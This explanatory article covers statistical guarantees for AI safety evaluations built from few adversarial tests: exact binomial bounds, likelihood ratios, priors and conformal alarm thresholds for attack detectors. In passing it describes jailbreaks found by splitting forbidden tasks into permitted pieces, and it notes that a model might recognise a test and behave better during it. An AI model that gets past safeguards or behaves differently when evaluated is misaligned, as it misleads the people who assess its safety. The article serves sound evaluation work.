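# Finite-sample statistical guarantees for AI safety evaluations with few adversarial tests

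## What a small set of attacks can be asked to show

A finite-sample statistical guarantee is a statement about an unknown rate, with a proved limit on the chance that the statement is false. The limit holds for any number of observations, however small. AI safety needs such guarantees because of adversarial testing, or red teaming. Before releasing a system such as a language model, its developer has people or programs try to make it misbehave, for example by coaxing it into writing malware. An attack here means one test input or conversation meant to make the system fail. Testing produces a list of attacks with a verdict on each. The list is often short, and the developer is mainly concerned about the attacks that are not on it.

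Some red teaming needs no statistics. One reproducible attack proves that a system can fail, and engineers can start repairing it without knowing how typical the attack was. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The open questions are how often a system fails and how many attacks its monitors miss.

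### Sixty attacks and a tolerance of 5%

Suppose a developer has 60 labelled attacks (n = 60) and will accept a rate of failures, or of missed attacks, of at most 5% (the tolerance, ε). That number of attacks is ordinary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test with 61 malicious coding prompts, another with 112 harmful computer-use tasks, and an outside firm's test with 24 scenarios built on known software vulnerabilities. Many practitioners work with fewer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual size of a hand-built test suite at 10 to 50 cases.

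The developer may want to show that a fixed system's failure rate, the probability that it behaves unsafely on an attack drawn from a stated population, is below 5%. The share of failures among the 60 attacks only estimates that rate. Three failures give an observed rate of 5%, but a system with a true failure rate of 10% would fail three times or fewer in about one set of 60 attacks in seven. The developer therefore needs a margin above the observed share, which binomial bounds supply. In Anthropic's coding test, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time without the extra safeguards that Anthropic may add in deployment. The resulting failure rate of nearly 10% on the prompts tested would not tempt anyone to claim a rate below 5%, though people would be tempted to make that claim if they observed a rate of 2% or 3%.

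The same 60 attacks can also be used to set a detector's threshold. A detector is a classifier or monitor that scores how suspicious each input is and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of attacks that raise no alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise one. A detector that raises an alarm on every input misses no attacks, but its false alarm rate is 100%. To limit false alarms, the developer wants the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate at or below 5%. Conformal methods choose this threshold from the attacks' scores.

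"Labelled" means something different in each task. Bounding a failure rate requires someone to judge the system's response to each attack. Setting a threshold requires someone to confirm that each input is a true instance of what the detector should catch, which can be harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, because they cannot say with confidence which transcripts are deceptive. For example, a model that lies after being told to play a liar may only be following instructions.

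Evaluators also need to define what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods in which one method succeeded if any of 392 replies was unsafe, while the other got only one reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. A system can therefore have a failure rate below 5% per reply but a much higher one per attacker when attackers keep trying.

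Ranking two systems by harm rate takes far more data than putting an upper bound on the harm rate of one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By contrast, 299 prompts are enough to give a system with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. A test with 60 attacks can reliably detect only large differences between systems.

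### Why the sets are small, and what they are samples of

Finding attacks that work against a well-defended system takes a great deal of labour. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty on Anthropic's earlier Fable model produced two jailbreaks, each specific to one task, from about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. At 500 hours per success, finding sixty working attacks would take one person about fifteen years, working full time. The time needed has also been rising. Computer Weekly reported that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours several model generations later. Failed attempts also count towards a failure rate and are much easier to produce, but a test set padded with clumsy attempts measures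 how well the system resists unskilled attackers.

Labelling also costs money. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic over roughly 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks, and reviewers then had to read the transcripts. In one, the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that the policy allows individually. Whether those ten are failures depends on how the evaluator defines failure, and no automatic grader could have settled that. Expert labels are expensive outside security too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per document.

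The way people collect attacks also keeps them from being a random sample of use. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of how well models follow the order of priority among their instructions, 127 paid workers attacked several versions of a model. They were told to refine their attacks step by step and were paid a bounty for success, usually $510 for each pairing of system and task type. A set gathered this way over-represents attacks that worked. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but Zhou and colleagues point out that cases chosen for their difficulty cannot show a system's average performance. The distortion is total when the developer keeps only the successes. The two jailbreaks from the bug bounty have a success rate of 100% against the model they broke, but only about one in 50,000 of the attempts behind them succeeded.

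Kaur compared the prompts in two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur grants that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because real attackers don't write like ordinary users either, and there is no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare with. Even without this evidence, a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two.

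The developer has to name the population of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that the evaluator write down a threat model that fixes the distribution of harmful goals, the conditions under which the attacker works and the criterion of success. If 60 attacks are drawn roughly at random from "attacks that a paid team of this skill writes in a week, with access to the model's replies", they can be informative about that population, but not about "everything that users will ever try".

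### Training, calibrating and testing

The 60 attacks have three competing uses. The developer can train on them, which means using them to fit the detector or repair the system. The developer can calibrate on them, which means using their scores to set the threshold; the attacks set aside for this form the calibration set. Or the developer can test on them to estimate how the finished system or detector will do on new attacks.

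Using one attack for two of these purposes can make a detector look better than it is. A detector that stores the 60 attacks and raises an alarm only on an exact match would catch all 60 but miss every other attack. Real detectors memorise less crudely, but the bias is in the same direction. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) traces the observation of this bias to Larson in 1931, and *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) calls an error rate measured on the training data the "apparent error". Testing on the attacks used for calibration causes a similar problem. If a developer sets the threshold so that exactly three of the 60 attacks fall below it, the miss rate on those attacks will be 5% however good or bad the detector is.

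The reuse is easy to overlook when nobody thinks of it as training. An engineer reads transcripts of the failures, rewrites the system prompt until the failures stop, and runs the same 60 attacks again. The second run tests whether the fixes worked, but it is no longer evidence about the failure rate on new attacks, because the 60 have become training data.

Detectors can perform much worse on new prompts than on public ones. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one prompt-attack detector had a perfect F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen prompts its F1 was zero, meaning it caught no attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the accuracy of the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0%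 on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, though another model lost only 6.5 points. Memorised test data could explain such drops, but so could a change in the type of prompt. Young's new prompts did differ in type from the public ones, and many were disguised as research or business requests.

Using the same attacks for training, model selection and evaluation can make results look better than they are. Separate sets prevent this, but splitting 60 attacks three ways leaves only 20 for each use. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), a study on predicting how people's lives turn out, separates its data into these three roles and also reserves half of its 4,242 records for a single final run. With 20 test attacks, each one is 5% of the test set, and a system that fails on exactly 5% of attacks would get through 20 independent ones without a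 failure more than a third of the time. A detector trained on 20 attacks will also usually be worse than one trained on all 60. Much of the theory in later sections aims to avoid the three-way split without inflating the results again.

### Independent and exchangeable attacks

Every guarantee depends on an assumption about how the tested attacks relate to one another and to future attacks. Two outcomes are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 100 attacks, five of which make the system fail. If the developer draws one at random, runs it, puts it back and draws again, the chance of a failure on the second draw is 5% whatever happened on the first.

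Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the indices, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) have the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement, even though these are not independent. If the developer does not return the first attack to the pool, a failure on the first draw lowers the chance of a failure on the second to 4 in 99, while a pass raises it to 5 in 99. The two orders of one failure and one pass are still equally likely, because "failure, then pass" has probability 5/100 × 95/99 and "pass, then failure" has probability 95/100 × 5/99.

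Some exchangeable sequences are much further from independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the tester finds a trick that always works, so that all 60 attacks succeed on heads and none succeed on tails. The outcomes are exchangeable because reordering them changes nothing, but all 60 give no more information than the first. This is why binomial bounds need independence. Conformal thresholds need only that the 60 attacks and the next one be exchangeable. The next attack's score is then equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 61, ties aside.

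The bounty hunters in *IH-Challenge* violate even the weaker condition, that the order of the attacks doesn't matter, because a worker who learns from each refusal writes a better fortieth attack than first. An attacker who has read the evaluation's results may later write even better ones.

### Guarantees that hold at n = 60

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large number of independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. With small samples the approximation can be poor. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy, and found that with 100 questions the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse at the low failure rates that matter in safety work. If the developer sees one failure in 60 attacks, the textbook interval runs from −1.6% to 4.9%. The lower end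 is impossible, and the developer could use the upper end to claim a failure rate below 5%. Yet a system whose true rate is exactly 5% produces one failure or none in 19% of such tests, while a 95% interval should err in that direction only 2.5% of the time. With no failures, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which wrongly implies that 60 attacks are enough to rule out any chance of failure.

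A finite-sample guarantee holds at the actual sample size n, whether that is 60 or 6, and its proof does not rely on n being large. The evaluator chooses an error probability δ, the accepted chance that unlucky data make the stated bound false. A guarantee is distribution-free if it also holds whatever the shape of the distribution that produced the data. This matters a great deal for suspicion scores, which may bunch at the extremes or fall into several clumps, one for each attack family (a group of attacks that share a template, technique or author). It matters little for failures, because the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome has only one unknown number. A distribution-free guarantee still requires independence or exchangeability, and it does not ensure that the detector is useful. If a detector scores attacks hardly higher than harmless messages, a conformal method will still keep the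 average miss rate to 5%, but only by setting the threshold so low that nearly every harmless message raises an alarm.

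## Bounding the failure rate of a fixed system

Suppose the developer runs n independent attacks from the stated population, once each, against a system that stays unchanged throughout the test. Let p be the failure rate and k the number of failures. Then k follows a binomial distribution in which only p is unknown. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses k to compute an upper bound on p without approximation.

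### The exact upper bound

The method considers each possible value of p and asks how often a system with that failure rate would do at least as well as the one tested, failing k times or fewer. That probability is

F(k; p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n attacks succeed. The upper bound U(k) is the value of p at which F(k; p) equals δ. At any higher failure rate, a result this good would have a probability below δ, so the developer rules those rates out. If every attack succeeds, U is 1.

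If a system fails in two of 60 attacks and δ = 5%, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 10.1%, about three times the observed 3.3%. A system with a failure rate of 5% would fail at most twice in 42% of such tests, so the result is no evidence against that rate. This probability falls to 13% at a failure rate of 8% and to 5%, the value of δ, at 10.1%.

The bound is false when U(k) is smaller than the true p. Because F(k; p) falls as p rises, this happens only when k is low enough that F(k; p) < δ at the true p. Let k* be the largest count for which F(k*; p) < δ. The bound is false only if the test produces k* or fewer failures, which has probability F(k*; p) < δ.

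Software computes U(k) as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Standard functions often return a two-sided interval, which splits δ between a lower and an upper limit. For no failures in 60 attacks, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 6.0%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 4.9%. A developer who cares only about the upper limit should choose the one-sided bound before seeing the data.

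The bound is often more cautious than necessary because the number of failures, k, can only be a whole number. If the true rate is 7%, the 95% bound from 60 attacks is false only when there are no failures, which happens 1.3% of the time.

### Tests with no failures

When k = 0 the sum has one term, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 5%, this bound is 4.87% with 60 attacks, 4.95% with 59, and 5.03% with 58. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence therefore needs at least 59 attacks, and the system must withstand all of them.

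The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so U is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 5% the numerator is 2.996, which makes the bound roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30. The rule slightly overstates the exact bound. For 60 clean attacks it gives 3/60 = 5%, which would not support a claim of "below 5%". At 99% confidence the numerator becomes 4.6, the exact bound for 60 clean attacks rises to 7.4%, and a claim of "below 5%" requires 90 clean attacks.

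A system can have a clean record and still carry a serious risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, so the clean record does not rule out a risk ten times that of the old agent.

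*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, and finds that supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" requires 2,995 clean documents. The paper also warns that the bound is not a posterior probability. The 95% is how often the method gives a true bound over repeated tests, not the chance that this particular system's failure rate is below 4.9%. The developer must also fix the number of attacks in advance. Later sections cover correlated attacks, grading errors and picking the best of many tested systems, each of which can make the stated bound too low.

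The bound also applies only to the failure rate that the developer sampled. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 60 attacks a hundred times each would measure the first precisely but would add no new attacks from the population. Sampling only one reply per attack, however, can miss failures that are rare for any single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% drew at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. A binomial bound based on single sampled replies is still valid,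 but only for the failure rate per reply.

### Allowing for a few failures

A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable systems. A system with a true failure rate of 2.5%, half the tolerance, withstands all 59 attacks only 22% of the time. The developer can plan a larger test that allows some failures. Each row below supports the same claim, a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence.

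| Failures allowed | Attacks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 40% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 47% | 93% |
| 11 | 361 | about 80% | over 99% |

The developer has to choose the row before testing. Starting with 59 attacks and moving to the next row after a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass, so the error probability rises above 5%.

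With only 60 attacks, a system is likely to pass only if it is much safer than the tolerance requires. But a failed test doesn't prove that the system is unacceptable. One failure in 60 gives an upper bound of 7.7%, so the true failure rate could be above or below 5%.

### Why the usual interval fails

The usual one-sided bound takes the observed share of failures, p̂ = k/n, and adds 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The square root estimates how much p̂ varies from one set of n tests to another, using p̂ in place of the unknown p. When p̂ is too low by chance, the estimated variation is too low as well, so the margin shrinks when a large one is most needed. With two failures in 60 tests, the formula gives 7.1%, compared with the exact bound of 10.1%. With no failures, the margin is zero.

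The error grows as systems become safer. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has no failures in 60 attacks 55% of the time, and the formula then gives an upper bound of 0%. The supposed 95% bound is therefore wrong in 55% of tests, and at a true rate of 0.5% it is wrong in 74%.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same collapse in real evaluations of language models. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some normal-approximation intervals had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Their simulations, which drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, also showed that bootstrap intervals contain the true accuracy too rarely. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, so if all 60 observed results are passes, every new sample will also be 60 passes.

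For general use, Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval to the exact one, which they consider too wide. The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but it calculates the variance at each candidate value of p and so keeps a sensible width at zero failures. It suits error bars on a chart, where containing the true rate about 95% of the time on average is enough. A safety claim needs a bound that holds with 95% confidence whatever the system's actual failure rate is. With the one-sided 95% Wilson bound, a developer could claim "below 5%" after 52 attacks with no failures. But a system with a failure rate of exactly 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

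### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur, who works at the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, measures the strength of a clean result by a likelihood ratio. This compares how probable the result is under two possible failure rates, a worrying one p₁ and an acceptable one p₀:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result does not distinguish the two rates. For 60 attacks with no failures, with 5% as the worrying rate and 2.5% as the acceptable one, Λ is 0.21. Someone who began with even odds should then favour the lower rate by nearly five to one. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.74, and the odds in favour of the lower rate are only about 1.35 to one.

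Kaur's table of sample sizes follows from this formula and the zero-failure bound. In the version below, the first row applies the same formulas to the running case. The other rows reproduce Kaur's figures, whose arithmetic is correct. The last three columns give the number of clean attacks needed to multiply the odds in favour of half the worrying rate by 2, 10 or 100.

| Worrying failure rate | Clean attacks to rule it out at 95% | Odds × 2 | Odds × 10 | Odds × 100 |
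|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 27 | 89 | 178 |
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The developer should demand a larger or smaller shift depending on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, Kaur's decision rule requires Λ to be 0.01 or less. In the running case, meeting that threshold takes 178 clean attacks, three times as many as the developer has.

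Some of Kaur's conclusions go beyond what the table supports. Kaur states that current public benchmarks support all of these claims at a failure rate of 1%, but the strongest claim takes 915 prompts, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has only 520. Kaur also argues that at this rate, a run of 520 prompts with no failures is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The calculation is right, but both results are evidence of safety. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a run with one failure favours the lower rate (Λ = 0.15), though less strongly than a run with none (Λ = 0.07).

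### Certifying one system and comparing two

Kaur's figures for AdvBench show how much harder it is to compare two systems than to certify that one system's failure rate is below a limit. AdvBench is large enough to certify a failure rate below 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would get through the whole benchmark without a failure only 0.5% of the time. But if a second system fails half as often, the power to detect the difference is only 22.6%. The expected counts are about 5 failures for the first system and 2.6 for the second, and chance alone often changes such counts by two or more.

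The gap between the tasks is smaller than these figures suggest, because the certification figure only limits the chance of passing a bad system, and a test that rarely passes bad systems may also rarely pass good ones. Suppose the developer's system has a true failure rate of 2.5% and the developer wants an 80% chance of success at either task. Certifying that the rate is below 5% takes about 360 attacks, as in the last row of the earlier table. Showing that the system is better than one with a rate of 5% takes about 710 attacks on each system. Comparison takes more attacks because both failure rates are uncertain, but 60 attacks are far too few for either task.

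### Testing the attacks on a known bad system

An attack that would not work even on a dangerous system cannot show that a system is safe. Kaur therefore rewrites the likelihood ratio in terms of q₁, the probability that the attack procedure produces a failure if the system is dangerous, and q₀, the same probability if the system is acceptable. If n independent runs of the whole procedure produce no failures, the ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. A hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as one run.

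In Kaur's illustration, a procedure with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10% gives a ratio of 0.11 after a single unsuccessful run. If q₀ is 85%, even five unsuccessful runs only bring the ratio to 0.13. Even if a procedure has a high success rate against dangerous systems, an unsuccessful run is weak evidence that a system is acceptable when the procedure succeeds almost as often against acceptable systems.

To measure q₁, the developer needs a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. An estimate of q₁ from the control also has sampling error. If all n runs against the control succeed, the exact lower bound on q₁ is δ^(1/n), which is 74% for ten runs at 95% confidence. Using 74% instead of 90% raises the ratio for one unsuccessful run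 from 0.11 to 0.29, making that run weaker evidence. The control may also be easier to break than the real target, particularly if the target can recognise a test and behave better during it. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system the developer already knows is acceptable.

### Failures too rare to find by blind sampling

Kaur concludes that below a certain failure rate, a clean result on a test set of any feasible size cannot provide useful evidence of safety. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, and a clean result must at least double the odds that the failure rate is p/2 rather than p, the cutoff for p is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts. The algebra is correct, but it assumes approximately independent trials that each fail with probability p. Kaur acknowledges that a better way of finding failures could move the cutoff.

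Angell and colleagues show one way to do so when the evaluator has access to a model's weights. They steer the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common and sample replies from the altered model. They weight each harmful verdict by the ratio of the reply's probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average of these weighted verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm rate for that prompt. This technique, importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply about 95% of the time.

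Other methods go further, but under narrower conditions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains the altered model to produce the rare event and reports an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The events were particular word fragments appearing in small models' output, chosen because their true probabilities could be checked. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but spends more of the budget on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. For models available only through an interface, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and needs as few as 200 evaluations.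 The method needs a graded score, such as the length of a runaway reply, instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. It also draws prompts from an artificial distribution, so its results are not failure rates in ordinary use.

With these methods, evaluators can estimate some very low failure rates from a feasible number of samples, but they do not get a proven upper bound. Yang and colleagues warn that the altered model may miss an entire kind of failure, making the estimate too low, while the usual diagnostics still look good. A proven upper bound has to allow for failures that the altered model produces no more often than the original, and for those the methods have no advantage over blind sampling.

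A proved lower bound is easier to get. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) searches the tree of possible replies to one prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, so it can show that a model is too dangerous but never that it is safe. Kaur's cutoff therefore still applies to developers who want to certify a system from pass-or-fail verdicts on independent attacks, but it is not a general limit on measuring rare failures.

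### What a prior adds and costs

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the developer believed about p before the test. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after k failures in n attacks the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior therefore acts like a extra failures and b extra passes added to the data. Unlike the exact bound, the posterior gives a probability that the failure rate is below a given value. It also gives the probability that the next attack will succeed. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after 60 attacks with no failures there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 4.8%, and a 1 in 62 probability that the next attack will succeed.

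Winkler and colleagues favour informative priors because a worst-case bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the mean of their posterior put it at 5.3%. The bound made the disorder look less likely because it is a deliberately high estimate of the false-positive rate.

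With few or no failures, however, the prior can largely determine the answer. In the contrast-agent example, a prior based on experience with the old agent lowers the 95% limit from 1.8% to 0.11% with the same 167 patients. Priors meant to be neutral also give different limits. After 60 attacks with no failures, the uniform prior gives a limit of 4.8%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 3.1% because it puts more weight on rates near zero. A system with a true failure rate of 3.2% would pass all 60 attacks 14% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys limit would be too low. The developer's stated 5% chance of error is correct only on average over systems whose failure rates follow the prior, and a regulator who doubts that this system is one of them has no reason to accept that figure.

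## Setting an alarm threshold from a few dozen attacks

The exact binomial bound applies to a finished system. If a detector still lacks a threshold, the developer must use the same few attacks both to set the threshold and to support a claim about it. Split conformal prediction solves this problem with a counting argument. It is called "split" because the developer trains the detector on one set of data and uses a separate calibration set only to choose the threshold.

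### The rule

Suppose the detector is finished and the developer has n attacks that played no part in building it. The developer then takes three steps:

1. Run the detector on every attack and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, which is ε(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, so that any input scoring at or above it raises an alarm.

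With 60 attacks and a tolerance of 5%, ε(n + 1) is 3.05, so k is 3. If the four lowest scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30, the threshold is the third lowest, 0.22, and the detector misses the two attacks that score below it.

This caution is needed because a threshold of 0.30, which misses three of the 60 attacks (exactly 5%), would miss the next attack with probability 4/61, or 6.6%.

The calibration attacks must also be new to the detector, because detectors tend to score their training attacks higher than fresh ones, which would make the threshold too high. The detector here includes everything that affects the score, such as the prompt and the version of the underlying model. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing filters, advises teams to freeze the whole scoring process before calibrating, and to calibrate again on fresh examples after any change.

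### Why the next attack is unlikely to get through

If the next attack and the 60 calibration attacks are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the next attack's score is equally likely to hold any of the 61 places when all the scores are sorted. The detector misses the attack only if its score is below the third-lowest calibration score. That puts it in one of the three lowest places, which has probability 3/61, or 4.9%. For n calibration scores and a threshold at the kth-lowest, the probability is k/(n + 1), and the developer chose k so that this cannot exceed ε. The guarantee is distribution-free because the argument uses only the order of the scores.

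The guarantee still holds when scores are tied. The detector misses the new attack only if at least n − k + 1 calibration attacks have strictly higher scores. In any list of n + 1 scores, at most k can have that many scores strictly above them, so the probability of a miss is still at most k/(n + 1). This bound requires the detector to raise an alarm when a score equals the threshold. If every attack scored 0.7 and the detector raised an alarm only above 0.7, it would miss all of them.

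Some software computes a conformal p-value for each input instead of a threshold:

p = (1 + number of calibration attacks that score no higher than the input) / (n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm when p is greater than ε, which produces the same alarms. An input that scores higher than only two of the 60 attacks has p = 3/61 = 4.9% and raises no alarm. The p-value measures how low the input's score is compared with the scores of known attacks, not the probability that the input is an attack.

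The 5% guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future attacks. The true miss rate at the developer's own threshold may therefore be higher or lower.

### How many attacks the rule needs

Because k is a whole number, it changes only at certain numbers of attacks. The table shows the rule for a 5% tolerance, assuming no ties.

| Attacks (n) | Threshold | Probability of missing the next attack |
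|---|---|---|
| 18 | none: alarm on everything | 0% |
| 19 | lowest score | 5.0% |
| 38 | lowest score | 2.6% |
| 39 | second-lowest score | 5.0% |
| 58 | second-lowest score | 3.4% |
| 59 | third-lowest score | 5.0% |
| 60 | third-lowest score | 4.9% |

With 18 attacks, k is zero. Even the lowest score is too high a threshold, because the next attack has a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of scoring below it, which exceeds the 5% tolerance. The detector can meet the guarantee only by raising an alarm on every input. The smallest useful calibration set has 1/ε − 1 attacks, rounded up, which is 9 for a tolerance of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With 60 attacks, the lowest possible tolerance is 1/61, or 1.6%.

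Nineteen attacks is far fewer than the 59 the binomial bound needs for the same 5%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a puzzle. Catching all of 30 dangerous situations isn't enough to show with high confidence that a fixed warning system's miss rate is below 5%, yet 30 situations are enough to tune a system with a provable 5% miss rate. Both claims hold because the binomial bound limits the true miss rate of one particular system with stated confidence, while the conformal rule limits only the average miss rate over possible tuning sets.

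Luo and colleagues make the difference in the number of examples needed look larger than it is. They say that the stronger claim takes a number proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for the conformal rule. That comparison uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, which would require about 600 examples at 95% confidence even with no misses. The exact binomial bound requires 59 under the same conditions.

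### The guarantee does not limit false alarms

The calibration set contains no harmless inputs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they will raise an alarm. With 60 attacks, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that score at least as high as the third-lowest attack, so the least suspicious attacks determine it. If 57 attacks score above 0.9 and the other three score like ordinary requests, the threshold falls within the range of ordinary requests' scores.

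Luo and colleagues tested both the miss rate and the false alarm rate on robots, with unsafe situations in place of attacks. Their driver-warning system used an existing model to predict how nearby traffic would move, and warned the driver if another vehicle would come too close. They drew only one trajectory from each recorded scene, because trajectories within a scene are correlated. On the nuScenes driving data, with 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration, the miss rate averaged over 100 random splits stayed within the proved bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

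The bound in their Proposition 1 is slightly weaker than the one above. With n unsafe examples and the algorithm set to ε, it limits the miss rate to ε + 1/(n + 1), because the algorithm in effect rounds ε(n + 1) up instead of down. A user who wants a miss rate of at most 5% must therefore set ε to 5% minus 1/(n + 1). With 60 examples, the setting is 3.4%, and the algorithm picks the same third-lowest score. With 19, the setting is zero and the system warns constantly, even though, by the rank argument, using the lowest of the 19 scores as the threshold would limit the miss rate to 5%.

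Their second system predicted whether a robot's grip on an object would fail. At a tolerance of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grips. At 10%, it missed 10% of failures, and false alarms fell to 4%. The researchers then mixed random noise into the score. False alarms rose with the amount of noise, but the miss rate stayed within the bound. When the score was only noise, the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of successful grips.

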